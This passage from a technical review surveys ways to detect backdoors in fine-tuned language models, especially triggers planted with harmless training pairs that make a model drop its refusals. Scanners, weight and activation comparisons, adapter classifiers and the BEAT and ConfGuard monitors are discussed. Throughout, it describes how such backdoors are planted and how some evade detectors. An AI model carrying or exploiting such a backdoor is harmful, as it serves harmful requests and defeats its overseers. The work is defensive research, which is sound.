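However, both tests made memorisation easier. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and all the planted answers in the first test repeated the same sentence. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted outputs, averaged by model and task. By contrast, planted pairs made up as little as 2% of Kong and colleagues' training data. If a model trained on that data repeated its examples in proportion, the trigger would appear in only about 10 of 510 outputs, and the largest group would probably contain something else.

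Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the first step on a model with a rarer and less uniform trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The model quoted the villain of a series of novels whenever a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for the series, however the user expressed it. The planted data was therefore fairly harmless, but the backdoor had nothing to do with refusals. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 10% of the training examples contained the trigger or something close to it, so about 50 of the texts would have been related to the backdoor if they had matched the proportions of the training data.

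This is a reason not to rely on memorisation to find a topic or style trigger. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's sampling premise, at a single setting, and Microsoft designed the scanner for fixed strings.

A backdoor that fixes only a harmless opening would also cause problems in the later steps of the search. The rest of the answer still depends on the question, so the model can't process the trigger separately to the same extent. The entropy falls only while the model writes the opening. If the model often opens in a similar way without the trigger, the divergence term will hardly change either.

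The final check for a fixed answer would then fail even if the scanner had found the right trigger. The check compares answers to different questions and averages three measures of similarity, which are the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in sequences of up to three tokens. To pass, the average has to change by more than 0.5. If the trigger gives every answer the same first five tokens, and the answers are 32 tokens long and share nothing else, the three measures are 0, 0.085 and 0.069, and the average is about 0.05. With a shared opening of 16 tokens, the average would still be only 0.22.

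Instead of this check, an auditor should compare attack success rates on harmful requests with and without each candidate trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for other scoring functions, so this wouldn't require a new scanner.

The extracted text can also partly replace the missing dataset. The auditor can pair each extracted question with its answer and test whether phrases in the questions are associated with particular openings in the answers. Suppose there are 510 distinct pairs, a phrase appears in 10 of the questions, and all 10 answers share an opening that also occurs in 50 of the other 500. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁵ after correcting for tests of 50,000 words. The model will probably repeat some examples many times, so there will be fewer distinct pairs to count.

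### Searching for the planted answer

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It relies on the strong links that training on a fixed answer creates between the answer's tokens, as Hasan and Hossain explain in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). Given the first token, the model may predict the next ones even without the trigger.

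BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It then extends the answer with tokens that have a high average probability over $n$ harmless prompts. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$y_k = \arg\max_v \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(v \mid x_i, y_{<k})$$

When the next token is uncertain, BAIT follows several continuations. It scores each complete string by the probabilities of its tokens, and another language model judges whether the string looks suspicious. The method needs token probabilities but not the model's weights, so an API user can run it only if the service returns the probabilities.

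BAIT's developers reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their models with the hostile sentence and reported lower detection rates than for their own scanner: 43% compared with 67% on the distilled Qwen models, 77% with 83% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 92% with 100% on Phi-4-mini. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so they are best treated as approximate. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the true answer, and then depended on the judge to identify the hostile one.

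The judge would not help with a harmless opening. In clean models too, each word of a polite agreement makes the next one likely, so BAIT would probably return several such phrases, and none would look suspicious. A long or unusual opening might stand out if the auditor compared its score with the base model's, but so could an honest company's answer template.

### Feeding the model its own answers

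Hasan and Hossain's own method, proposed in August 2026, needs only the model's text. The auditor sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the first message of a new conversation, for up to ten steps. The method relies on the text drifting towards the fine-tuning data and eventually containing a trigger. The auditor stops when an answer contains something they recognise as malicious.

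The researchers tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 first messages for each. The method flagged five of the six models and 23 of the 120 chains. Sending the same message ten times, without feeding back the answers, set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

Five backdoored models produced alarms, but the evidence is clear only for Qwen-3, with 10 alarms in 20 chains against none for its clean version, and Mistral, with 7 against none. Granite-4.0, with 4 against none, is borderline (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05). Phi-4 produced one alarm with the backdoor and none without. Llama-3.2 produced one with the backdoor and two without, because the clean model mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Gemma-3 never produced an alarm.

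More chains increase the chance of finding a backdoor. If each chain succeeds independently with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one of $N$ chains succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - \pi)^N$$

With $\pi = 5\%$, the chance that at least one of 20 chains succeeds is 64%. Running more chains also raises the chance of a false alarm. On clean models, 2 of 120 chains gave false alarms, and if every clean model had that rate, 20 chains would wrongly flag about 29% of them. Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but this limit comes from the same data and needs to be tested on other models.

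The training data also made drift unusually likely. Backdoor examples made up 80% of it, and most were about stealing login details or similar secrets. Their questions were openly malicious, and their answers were names of attack types, which a program can easily recognise.

With a benign-pair backdoor, a chain could reach a planted question without raising an alarm, because the model would answer it politely and correctly. The auditor would have to use the chains to collect candidate triggers. They could then add a harmful request to each text and see whether the model answers the request. Twenty chains of ten steps give at most 200 texts to test, far fewer than a pool search requires, and the test works through an API. It would find the trigger only if one of those texts contained it.

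## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Searching a model for triggers also finds weaknesses that existed before fine-tuning. An auditor who has the base model can exclude these by examining only what fine-tuning changed. With an adapter, this change is the product $AB$ of its two thin matrices. The auditor doesn't need the training data or a guess at the trigger, but the base model must be the one that was fine-tuned and must not already contain the backdoor.

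An auditor can compare the two models' weights, activations or output probabilities. Comparing weights means subtracting one model's matrices from the other's, and it requires no text at all. To compare activations, the auditor runs both models on the same ordinary text and averages the difference:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left[ h^{F}_{\ell,p}(x) - h^{B}_{\ell,p}(x) \right]$$

Here $h^F$ and $h^B$ are the activations of the fine-tuned model and the base model at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ of a text $x$, and $N$ is the number of texts. One such method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses the first five tokens of 10,000 texts.

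Diff Mining compares the output probabilities of the fine-tuned and base models at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, and it then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded.

The activation and output methods can find a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on text without the trigger. Such traces can exist even when they aren't noticeable in the answers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to bring up whales when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model never mentioned whales in their tests, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first.

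### From a weight change to a list of words

For each token, a language model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice, and the model turns its final value into scores for the next token. The weight method looks at the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned one and splits the difference by singular value decomposition:

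$$\Delta W = W^{F} - W^{B} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

If the matrix receives an input $m$, the fine-tuned model writes this much more into the residual stream than the base model would:

$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} m)\, u_i$$

$v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction the layer adds to its output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main directions that fine-tuning added to the layer's output.

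A toy model with a two-number residual stream shows the calculation. Suppose fine-tuning changes one matrix as follows:

$$W^B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change has rank one, so everything it adds to the layer's output lies along a single direction, $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The auditor interprets this direction by multiplying it by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with rows (1, 0) for "fern", (0, 1) for "sure" and (0, −1) for "sorry". The scores are then 0.8 for "fern", 0.6 for "sure" and −0.6 for "sorry".

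A singular vector has no fixed sign, because $u v^{\top}$ equals $(-u)(-v)^{\top}$, so the auditor also decodes $-u$, which puts "sorry" first. From these two lists alone, the auditor can't tell whether the fine-tuning made the model more or less apologetic.

### Two lenses

The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a direction, as if the remaining layers would leave that direction unchanged. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model but often a poor one in the middle, where later layers still rotate, amplify and mix what they receive.

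The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers do. It averages, over many passages of ordinary text, how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects its final value:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $L$ is the last layer, $t$ the position of the change and $t'$ any position from there on. The auditor multiplies $u$ by $J_\ell$ before applying the output matrix. In the toy model, suppose the later layers halve the first number and double the second. The direction (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 1.2), and the scores become 1.2 for "sure", 0.4 for "fern" and −1.2 for "sorry". The logit lens had put "fern" first.

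Computing $J_\ell$ takes many passes through the model, but $J_\ell$ depends only on the base model, so it can be reused for every fine-tuned version. A refinement called the J++-lens averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations, then gives less weight to groups whose readings make little sense.

### Five backdoors in one small model

Earlier studies had tested the weight, activation and output methods on different models and scored them in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with five backdoors:

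- a trigger string makes the model repeat a hostile sentence
- another string makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales
- any question about a certain businessman makes it take a negative view of him

They planted the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. They also trained a harder-to-detect version of each of the six models, which gave 12 settings in all.

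The whale backdoors were planted with harmless question-answer pairs, but they don't affect refusals. The only backdoor that removes refusals was planted with harmful answers. The study therefore doesn't directly test a backdoor that is planted with harmless pairs and makes a model answer harmful requests.

To score a method, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words that name the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale", and checked how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. The weight method decodes four directions from each of the two matrices in a layer, with both signs, so it produces 16 lists per layer. If $r_\ell(t)$ is token $t$'s best rank at layer $\ell$, its combined score is

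$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

This scoring favours tokens that rank high in many layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a token that ranks first in one layer gets only 0.016 from that layer.

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It put a target word among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best or joint best in 10. It ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens rarely improved the combined rank, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

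An auditor doesn't know the target word, so they have to read the lists. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the combined list from the best method began with "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t" and "i". "Whale" stands out because it is the only one that names a subject.

### Clean controls

A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something related to a word, but the training questions, rather than the backdoor, may have caused the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a clean control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers, which were refusals for harmful requests. The table gives the best combined rank of any target word in the six original models and their controls. The weight columns use the J++-lens, and the activation columns use the logit lens.

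| Backdoor | Weights, backdoored | Weights, control | Activations, backdoored | Activations, control | Outputs, backdoored | Outputs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of a person | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 | 116 | 1,641 |
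| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 | 16,100 | 714 |

Comparing either weights or outputs clearly detects the first three backdoors, since the target ranks near the top in the backdoored model and far down in the control.

Both backdoors for harmful compliance worked. With the trigger, the fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of new harmful requests and the LoRA model with 73%, compared with 0% and 5% without it. No single word names this behaviour, so the target was a set of up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The weight method ranked one of these words first for the LoRA model, but this is weak evidence of a backdoor because the best refusal word for the control, which had no backdoor, ranked second. The method had detected that the fine-tuning dealt with refusals, which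 was equally true of the control.

With all the weights trained, the gap in rank was wider, at 7 against 44. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this gap small, and they trained each model only once, so they can't say how much such ranks vary from run to run. The activation and output methods ranked refusal words lower in these two backdoored models than in the controls, so an auditor who took a high rank as a warning would have suspected the controls.

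The size of the target set also matters. If the 72,558 tokens were in random order, a single target word would have an average rank of about 36,000, but the best-ranked of 15 would average about 4,500. A rank of 1,540 for the best-ranked refusal word is therefore much less impressive than the same rank for "hate" alone.

These controls don't rule out every innocent explanation. An aquarium might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales, and the weight method would probably put "whale" first for that model too. The auditor would have to compare the list with what the uploader says the model is for.

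### Why a cooperative opening is a hard target

A benign-pair backdoor might leave even less evidence, because the words that open a cooperative answer are among the most common a chat model writes. Petrowitsch and colleagues excluded pronouns, function words and polite phrases from their targets because nearly all answers contain them, and many cooperative openings consist of such words. An auditor would probably notice "whale" near the top of a list but would have little reason to investigate "sure" or "here".

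Ordinary instruction tuning changes these words as well. If a company trains a model on helpful replies written by its staff, the model learns to open its replies the way they do. The weight difference will reflect that, so the opening would rank high in a clean model too, much as the refusal words did in the LoRA control.

Refusal words may not help either. They ranked high in the experiments on harmful compliance partly because the training data contained hundreds of refusals. A file of harmless question-answer pairs contains none. If the service adds some as a precaution, refusal words may rank high for every customer, whether or not their file plants a backdoor.

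Detection also depends on the share of training data that is planted. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, planted examples made up 20–50% of the training data, while Kong and colleagues planted backdoors with 2%. Suppose honest training changes a matrix along ten directions with singular values from 10 down to 1, and a backdoor planted with a small share of the data adds an eleventh with a value of 0.5. A method that examines only the first four directions would miss it. Petrowitsch and colleagues name this as a limitation and did not test smaller shares.

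An auditor can partly make up for this with several clean controls. A service could fine-tune the same base on 19 other customers' files for similar tasks and decode each resulting model in the same way. If the suspect model is no different from the rest, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a given opening ranks higher in it than in any control. Such a ranking is therefore weak evidence if the auditor tested only one opening, and no evidence if they searched through dozens. A legitimate template could also explain it. But if the opening ranks equally high in the controls, the auditor can disregard it.

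### Reading the trigger from the weights

The weights may also point to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream, because these have to respond to a trigger before the model can act on it. For these matrices the input patterns $v_i$ lie in the residual stream, so the auditor can compare them with the activation $h(t)$ that each token $t$ produces in a short message:

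$$c_i(t) = \frac{|v_i^{\top} h(t)|}{\lVert h(t) \rVert}$$

The method converts these values into standard scores over the vocabulary, takes each token's highest score at each layer, and averages these scores over the first eight layers. It needs one short run of the model per token, which takes far less computation than a search that generates answers to harmful requests.

For harmful compliance, the trigger word ranked first with both kinds of training. For the two topic triggers, a word for classical music ranked second and a word for the businessman ranked first. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, and the words "hate" and "whale" came first. Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute this to answers that repeat the same words every time.

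The controls again produced almost the same result. The trigger ranked first in both harmful-compliance controls, and the topic words ranked third and second in their own controls. A high rank therefore means that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a word, but the word may have no effect on refusals. The list still gives auditors a few candidates to test, by adding each one to harmful requests and comparing the two models' attack success rates.

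This could work on a benign-pair backdoor because the trigger determines the form of the answer whether or not the answer is harmful. But if every planted answer opens with the same words, those words might rank above the trigger, as "hate" did. A trigger that is an ordinary phrase would also be harder to find than a rare word, since the method scores single tokens.

No single method withstood both evasions that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, so an auditor should combine a weight comparison with one based on activations or outputs.

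### Flagging requests by weight directions

A monitor can use the same weight directions without decoding them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest directions from each of the two writing matrices in each layer. For each direction, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations over a large sample of normal traffic. If the similarity for any token of a new request falls outside that range, the monitor flags the request and widens the range to include it. A second request with the same trigger may then pass, so the operator has to investigate the first alarm.

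The false positive rate has a simple bound. If the monitor has seen $n - 1$ normal requests, the next one has a chance of at most $2/n$ of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction. With $t$ directions,

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

approximately. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 requests. The bound is a worst case, and the real rate can fall sooner.

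Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They calibrated it on two public collections of conversations.

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the request | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate on calibration traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, fifth model | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
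| All weights trained, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93–100%, which leaves out the fifth LoRA model. The paper attributes that model's poor result to trigger words that were common in the calibration traffic, and reports a much better result with other words. Triggers that are common phrases are therefore harder to detect, because normal traffic will already have widened the calibrated range. The LoRA percentages are all multiples of 1/33, so the test set may have been small.

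Methods that look for clusters in activations can fail when a sample contains few triggered requests, a problem that using weights avoids. In one of the models with poisoned feedback, the two main directions of variation in the activations separated triggered requests from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. A single direction taken from the weights separated them cleanly, for both harmful and harmless requests. Its success on harmless requests is encouraging for detecting benign-pair backdoors, whose training data ties the trigger to harmless questions. But Zhong and Raghunathan tested no backdoor planted that way, and if the planted pairs were a small share of the training data, the relevant direction might fall outside the top 20.

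An auditor can also use the monitor before release by running a large collection of conversations through the model and reading those that fall at the ends of each range. This can expose a backdoor only if the collection contains its trigger.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A plain comparison of activations picks up everything that the fine-tuning changed, innocent or not. Haselhorst and colleagues first train the innocent differences away. They take a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's exact base, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

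$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{\ell} \lVert h^{R}_\ell(x; \theta) - h^{S}_\ell(x) \rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the reference model in training and $S$ the suspect. If the prompts don't include the trigger or anything like it, the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then scores new prompts by how far the two models still differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h^R_\ell(x), h^S_\ell(x)\big) \Big)$$

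The highest-scoring prompts should be close to the trigger. A group of prompts that only mentioned a series of novels scored about six standard deviations above normal for the model that quotes the series' villain to obsessive fans.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They scored each ranking by nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first and falls as those groups are ranked lower. If only one group is relevant, ranking it tenth gives about 0.29. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17–0.31 for random order. The language model that wrote the groups was not told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor's own collection might not contain any such groups.

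Three of the eight models have backdoors that remove refusals. They scored 0.48, 0.85 and 0.80, where chance would give 0.20, 0.31 and 0.31. In the last two, the trigger is an arbitrary string, so no ordinary prompt lies near it. Their high scores seem to come from differences in how the suspect and reference models handle harmful requests in general. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that some difference of this kind appears between any two separately trained chat models, and the reference they used for these suspects was only from the same family. From a high score in such a case, an auditor would know to look at the model's refusals, but not which trigger to try.

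When the experimenters trained the villain backdoor to resist this detector, the backdoor activated on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The group about the novels then ranked between 9th and 86th out of 518, instead of first. The experimenters tried this on only one backdoor.

None of these tests used a backdoor that removes refusals and was planted with harmless pairs. Against such a backdoor, the method should work best if the trigger is a rare topic or style, since related prompts would then also score high. It may fail if the trigger is a common phrase. If 1% of the 10,000 matching prompts contained the phrase, the reference would be trained on 100 examples of how the suspect responds to it and could learn the same response.

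### Classifying adapters from their weights

The operator of an adapter repository may want to screen thousands of adapters without running any. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five numbers from the adapter's change to each of four attention matrices at one late layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values' shares, and how heavy-tailed the entries are. A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

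The classifier has to learn from labelled examples. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it then classified another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters without error.

Despite the perfect score, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, because the test included only 50 clean adapters. That rate would mean 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000. The 50 clean adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters, so they covered new training runs but no new tasks. The backdoors appear to have produced a fixed word, and the method relies on such simple responses dominating the weight change. A benign-pair backdoor produces long answers that vary with the question, so its effect on the weights may be less concentrated. Testing this would require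 planting about a hundred such backdoors in each model family and training the classifier on them.

Such classifiers can transfer poorly between models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters for a model that recognises malicious prompts, using a backdoor that made the model classify them as harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one statistic, the variation in the size of the weight change across matrices, separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly (a ROC-AUC of 1.0). On a 7-billion-parameter version it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and no similar statistic scored above 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of planted examples did, although the comparison included only four clean adapters.

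The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a separate threshold for each rank, but setting these thresholds again requires labelled adapters. Lelle's other detector, which ran the adapters on a set of test phrases, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

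*LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures something closer to the harm, namely how far an adapter moves the base model's direction in activation space associated with refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters moved this direction much further than an adapter trained on an ordinary task. The measure needs no trigger or labelled backdoors, and it might respond to a benign-pair backdoor if that also shifts the direction. But one clean adapter is too few to set a threshold. Qi and colleagues found that harmless chat summaries alone could weaken Llama-2's refusals, so some clean adapters may also move the direction a long way.

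## Monitoring requests and answers in use

A filter that passed every training pair can still catch a benign-pair backdoor attack in use, because the model's answers to triggered harmful requests are harmful even though the training pairs are not. In the main experiments by Kong and colleagues, GPT-4o, one of their two judges, found most of the answers to triggered requests harmful, so a live filter that always agreed with GPT-4o would have flagged those answers. They ran DuoGuard, a smaller classifier, only on training data and don't report how many of the answers a classifier like it would catch.

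The request is usually harmful as well, so the operator has a second chance to catch the exchange. If a filter on requests misses 20% of harmful requests and a filter on answers misses 20% of harmful answers, both miss in 4% of cases if their errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a subject that is hard for one filter is likely to be hard for the other.

### When a filter on answers fails

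The simplest failure is having no filter. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but not the publisher's filters, and many people run models without adding their own. This matters more when the model is part of somebody else's product than when the attacker is the only user, since the attacker could remove the refusals from a private copy anyway. *Probe before You Talk* describes a publisher who offers a backdoored model through an API, and a developer who builds an application on it without knowing about the trigger. The developer is then responsible for whatever the application writes.

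A filter can also miss a harmful answer because its threshold is too high or it doesn't cover the subject. If the service shows an answer word by word, the filter has to check it in parts, or the user will have read the harmful text before the filter checks it.

A filter can block a harmful answer without showing that the model has a backdoor. Clean fine-tunes in Kong and colleagues' experiments answered 3–4% of harmful requests, so a blocked answer may come from an ordinary weakness rather than a trigger phrase in the request.

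### BEAT: a test for lost refusals

BEAT, the method that *Probe before You Talk* introduces, checks whether a user's request makes the model stop refusing something else. It has four steps:

1. Choose a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. BEAT picks the candidate whose sampled replies are most alike, since these are nearly always refusals.
2. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten tokens of each reply. The operator does this once and stores the results.
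3. For each incoming request, send the probe followed by the request and sample another ten replies of ten tokens.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of replies, and flag the request if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A small language model turns each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. If $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between reply $i$ to the probe alone and reply $j$ to the probe with the request, the earth mover's distance between the sets is

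$$D = \min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = \sum_i f_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}, \quad f_{ij} \ge 0$$

where $K = 10$ and $f_{ij}$ is the share of reply $i$ that the calculation matches with reply $j$. Because the sets are the same size, $D$ is the average distance over the best one-to-one pairing.

Suppose the distance between two refusals is 0, and the distance between a refusal and a cooperative reply is 0.8. The probe alone gets ten refusals. With an ordinary request attached, it gets nine refusals and one cooperative reply, so $D = 0.08$. With a triggered request attached, it gets two refusals and eight cooperative replies, so $D = 0.64$. Any threshold between these values separates the two requests.

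The main tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, each with three backdoors whose triggers were a word, a phrase and a long passage. They also covered five versions of Llama-2-7B with backdoors from poisoned human feedback. With two sets of harmful requests, this made 28 combinations. In all of them, BEAT caught every triggered request at a false positive rate of 5%, and the ROC-AUC was at least 0.984. A perplexity check based on ONION caught 46% to 62% of them on average at the same false positive rate. BEAT also caught every triggered request in smaller tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

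Those figures are based on the best threshold for each test. In practice, an operator can run BEAT on a sample of clean requests and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. When the experimenters did this for Llama-3.1 and Mistral, BEAT caught 99–100% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged 5–8% of clean ones. The test sets had only a few hundred requests, too few to show how BEAT would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

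For each check, the model reads the probe and the request and generates ten replies of ten tokens each, or 100 tokens in total. If an average answer has 400 tokens, BEAT increases generated text by a quarter. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling the ten replies took 0.67 seconds when the model produced them together and 2.78 seconds when it produced them one after another. The whole check took about 0.9 seconds per request.

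### Why refusal is the better signal

Many detectors look for particular content in the output, such as a fixed sentence or a malicious link. A backdoor that removes refusals produces no such content, because each answer depends on what the user asked. BEAT directly measures what the triggered answers have in common, which is that the model didn't refuse. It therefore doesn't matter whether the attacker planted the backdoor with harmful or harmless pairs, as long as the trigger makes the model stop refusing.

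The ten-token sample also suits a benign-pair backdoor, because such a backdoor works by changing the opening of the answer, which is the only part BEAT checks. BEAT would probably also flag triggered requests to Kong and colleagues' weaker versions, even though most of the answers to those requests did little harm.

In principle, BEAT can detect a trigger even in a harmless request. If a customer happens to use the trigger in a question about ferns, the answer is harmless and a content filter has nothing to flag. But BEAT attaches a harmful probe to the question, and the model may stop refusing that probe. Every triggered request in the tests was harmful, so they didn't cover this case.

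BEAT's tests also did not include a benign-pair backdoor. The fine-tuned models all learned from harmful answers, with 50 planted examples among 150. BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99 with only ten planted examples, which is encouraging, but those ten were still harmful. Kong and colleagues' backdoors failed on some harmful requests. If a trigger works on 75% of such requests, there is a 25% chance that it will fail on a single probe. With three probes, the chance that it will fail on all of them is about 1.6%, assuming the failures are independent.

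Using several probes also helps with unusual triggers. When the trigger was a grammatical pattern, joining the request to a probe could disturb the pattern, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.937. Using three probes raised it to 0.965. *The Model Plants the Trigger* found that a trigger can also appear in the model's own earlier answer, so a monitor has to read the whole conversation.

BEAT failed when the attacker knew the exact probe before planting the backdoor (ROC-AUC 0.43), so an operator should keep the probes secret and change them regularly. Against another backdoor designed to evade it, BEAT did no better than chance with ten-token samples but reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 with 50-token samples. An operator could limit the extra computation by using longer samples on only a random subset of requests.

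BEAT also flags jailbreaks that don't rely on a backdoor. On a clean Vicuna-7B model, it caught between 55% and 96% of requests that used three known jailbreak methods. An operator will want to stop those requests too, but an alarm shows only that something in the request weakens refusals, not that anybody planted a backdoor.

### ConfGuard: unusually certain text

*ConfGuard* instead monitors how certain the model is of each token in its answer. It counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99, and resets the count to zero at any other token. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard flags the answer and stops generation.

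The method relies on repetition in the training data. If an attacker plants one fixed sentence in a share $\lambda$ of $|D|$ examples and training passes over the data $E$ times, the model sees the sentence

$$F = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and a share of 10%, that is 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean answer only three times. The model learns the planted sentence so well that it writes it with almost no uncertainty. In ordinary text, there is nearly always a point within a few words where the sentence could continue in more than one way.

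The tests used three models and five triggers, including rare words, a sentence structure and writing styles. Each trigger made the model write one fixed malicious command. The table lists the detection rate, then the false positive rate, both averaged over the five triggers.

| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
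| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates count only answers that contained the whole planted sentence, so they are slightly higher than they would be if all triggered requests were counted. Some poor results also don't show in the averages. The full version of *ConfGuard* includes two other fixed sentences, and with one of them the false positive rate reached 60% for Qwen on the common-sense questions. The clean answers in that dataset all followed one short pattern, so a model could predict those with near certainty too.

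ConfGuard's main advantage is its low overhead. An answer took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without, and it used no additional memory. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, so an API user can run it if the service returns that probability.

### Would a short opening set it off?

All of ConfGuard's tests used backdoors with a fixed malicious sentence. A benign-pair backdoor may fix only the opening of the answer, and whether ConfGuard detects it then depends mainly on the opening's length. ConfGuard would usually miss a five-token opening, because detection would also require the model to be almost certain of the next five tokens, which vary with the question. Fixed phrases later in the answer don't add to the count, because it restarts after every uncertain token.

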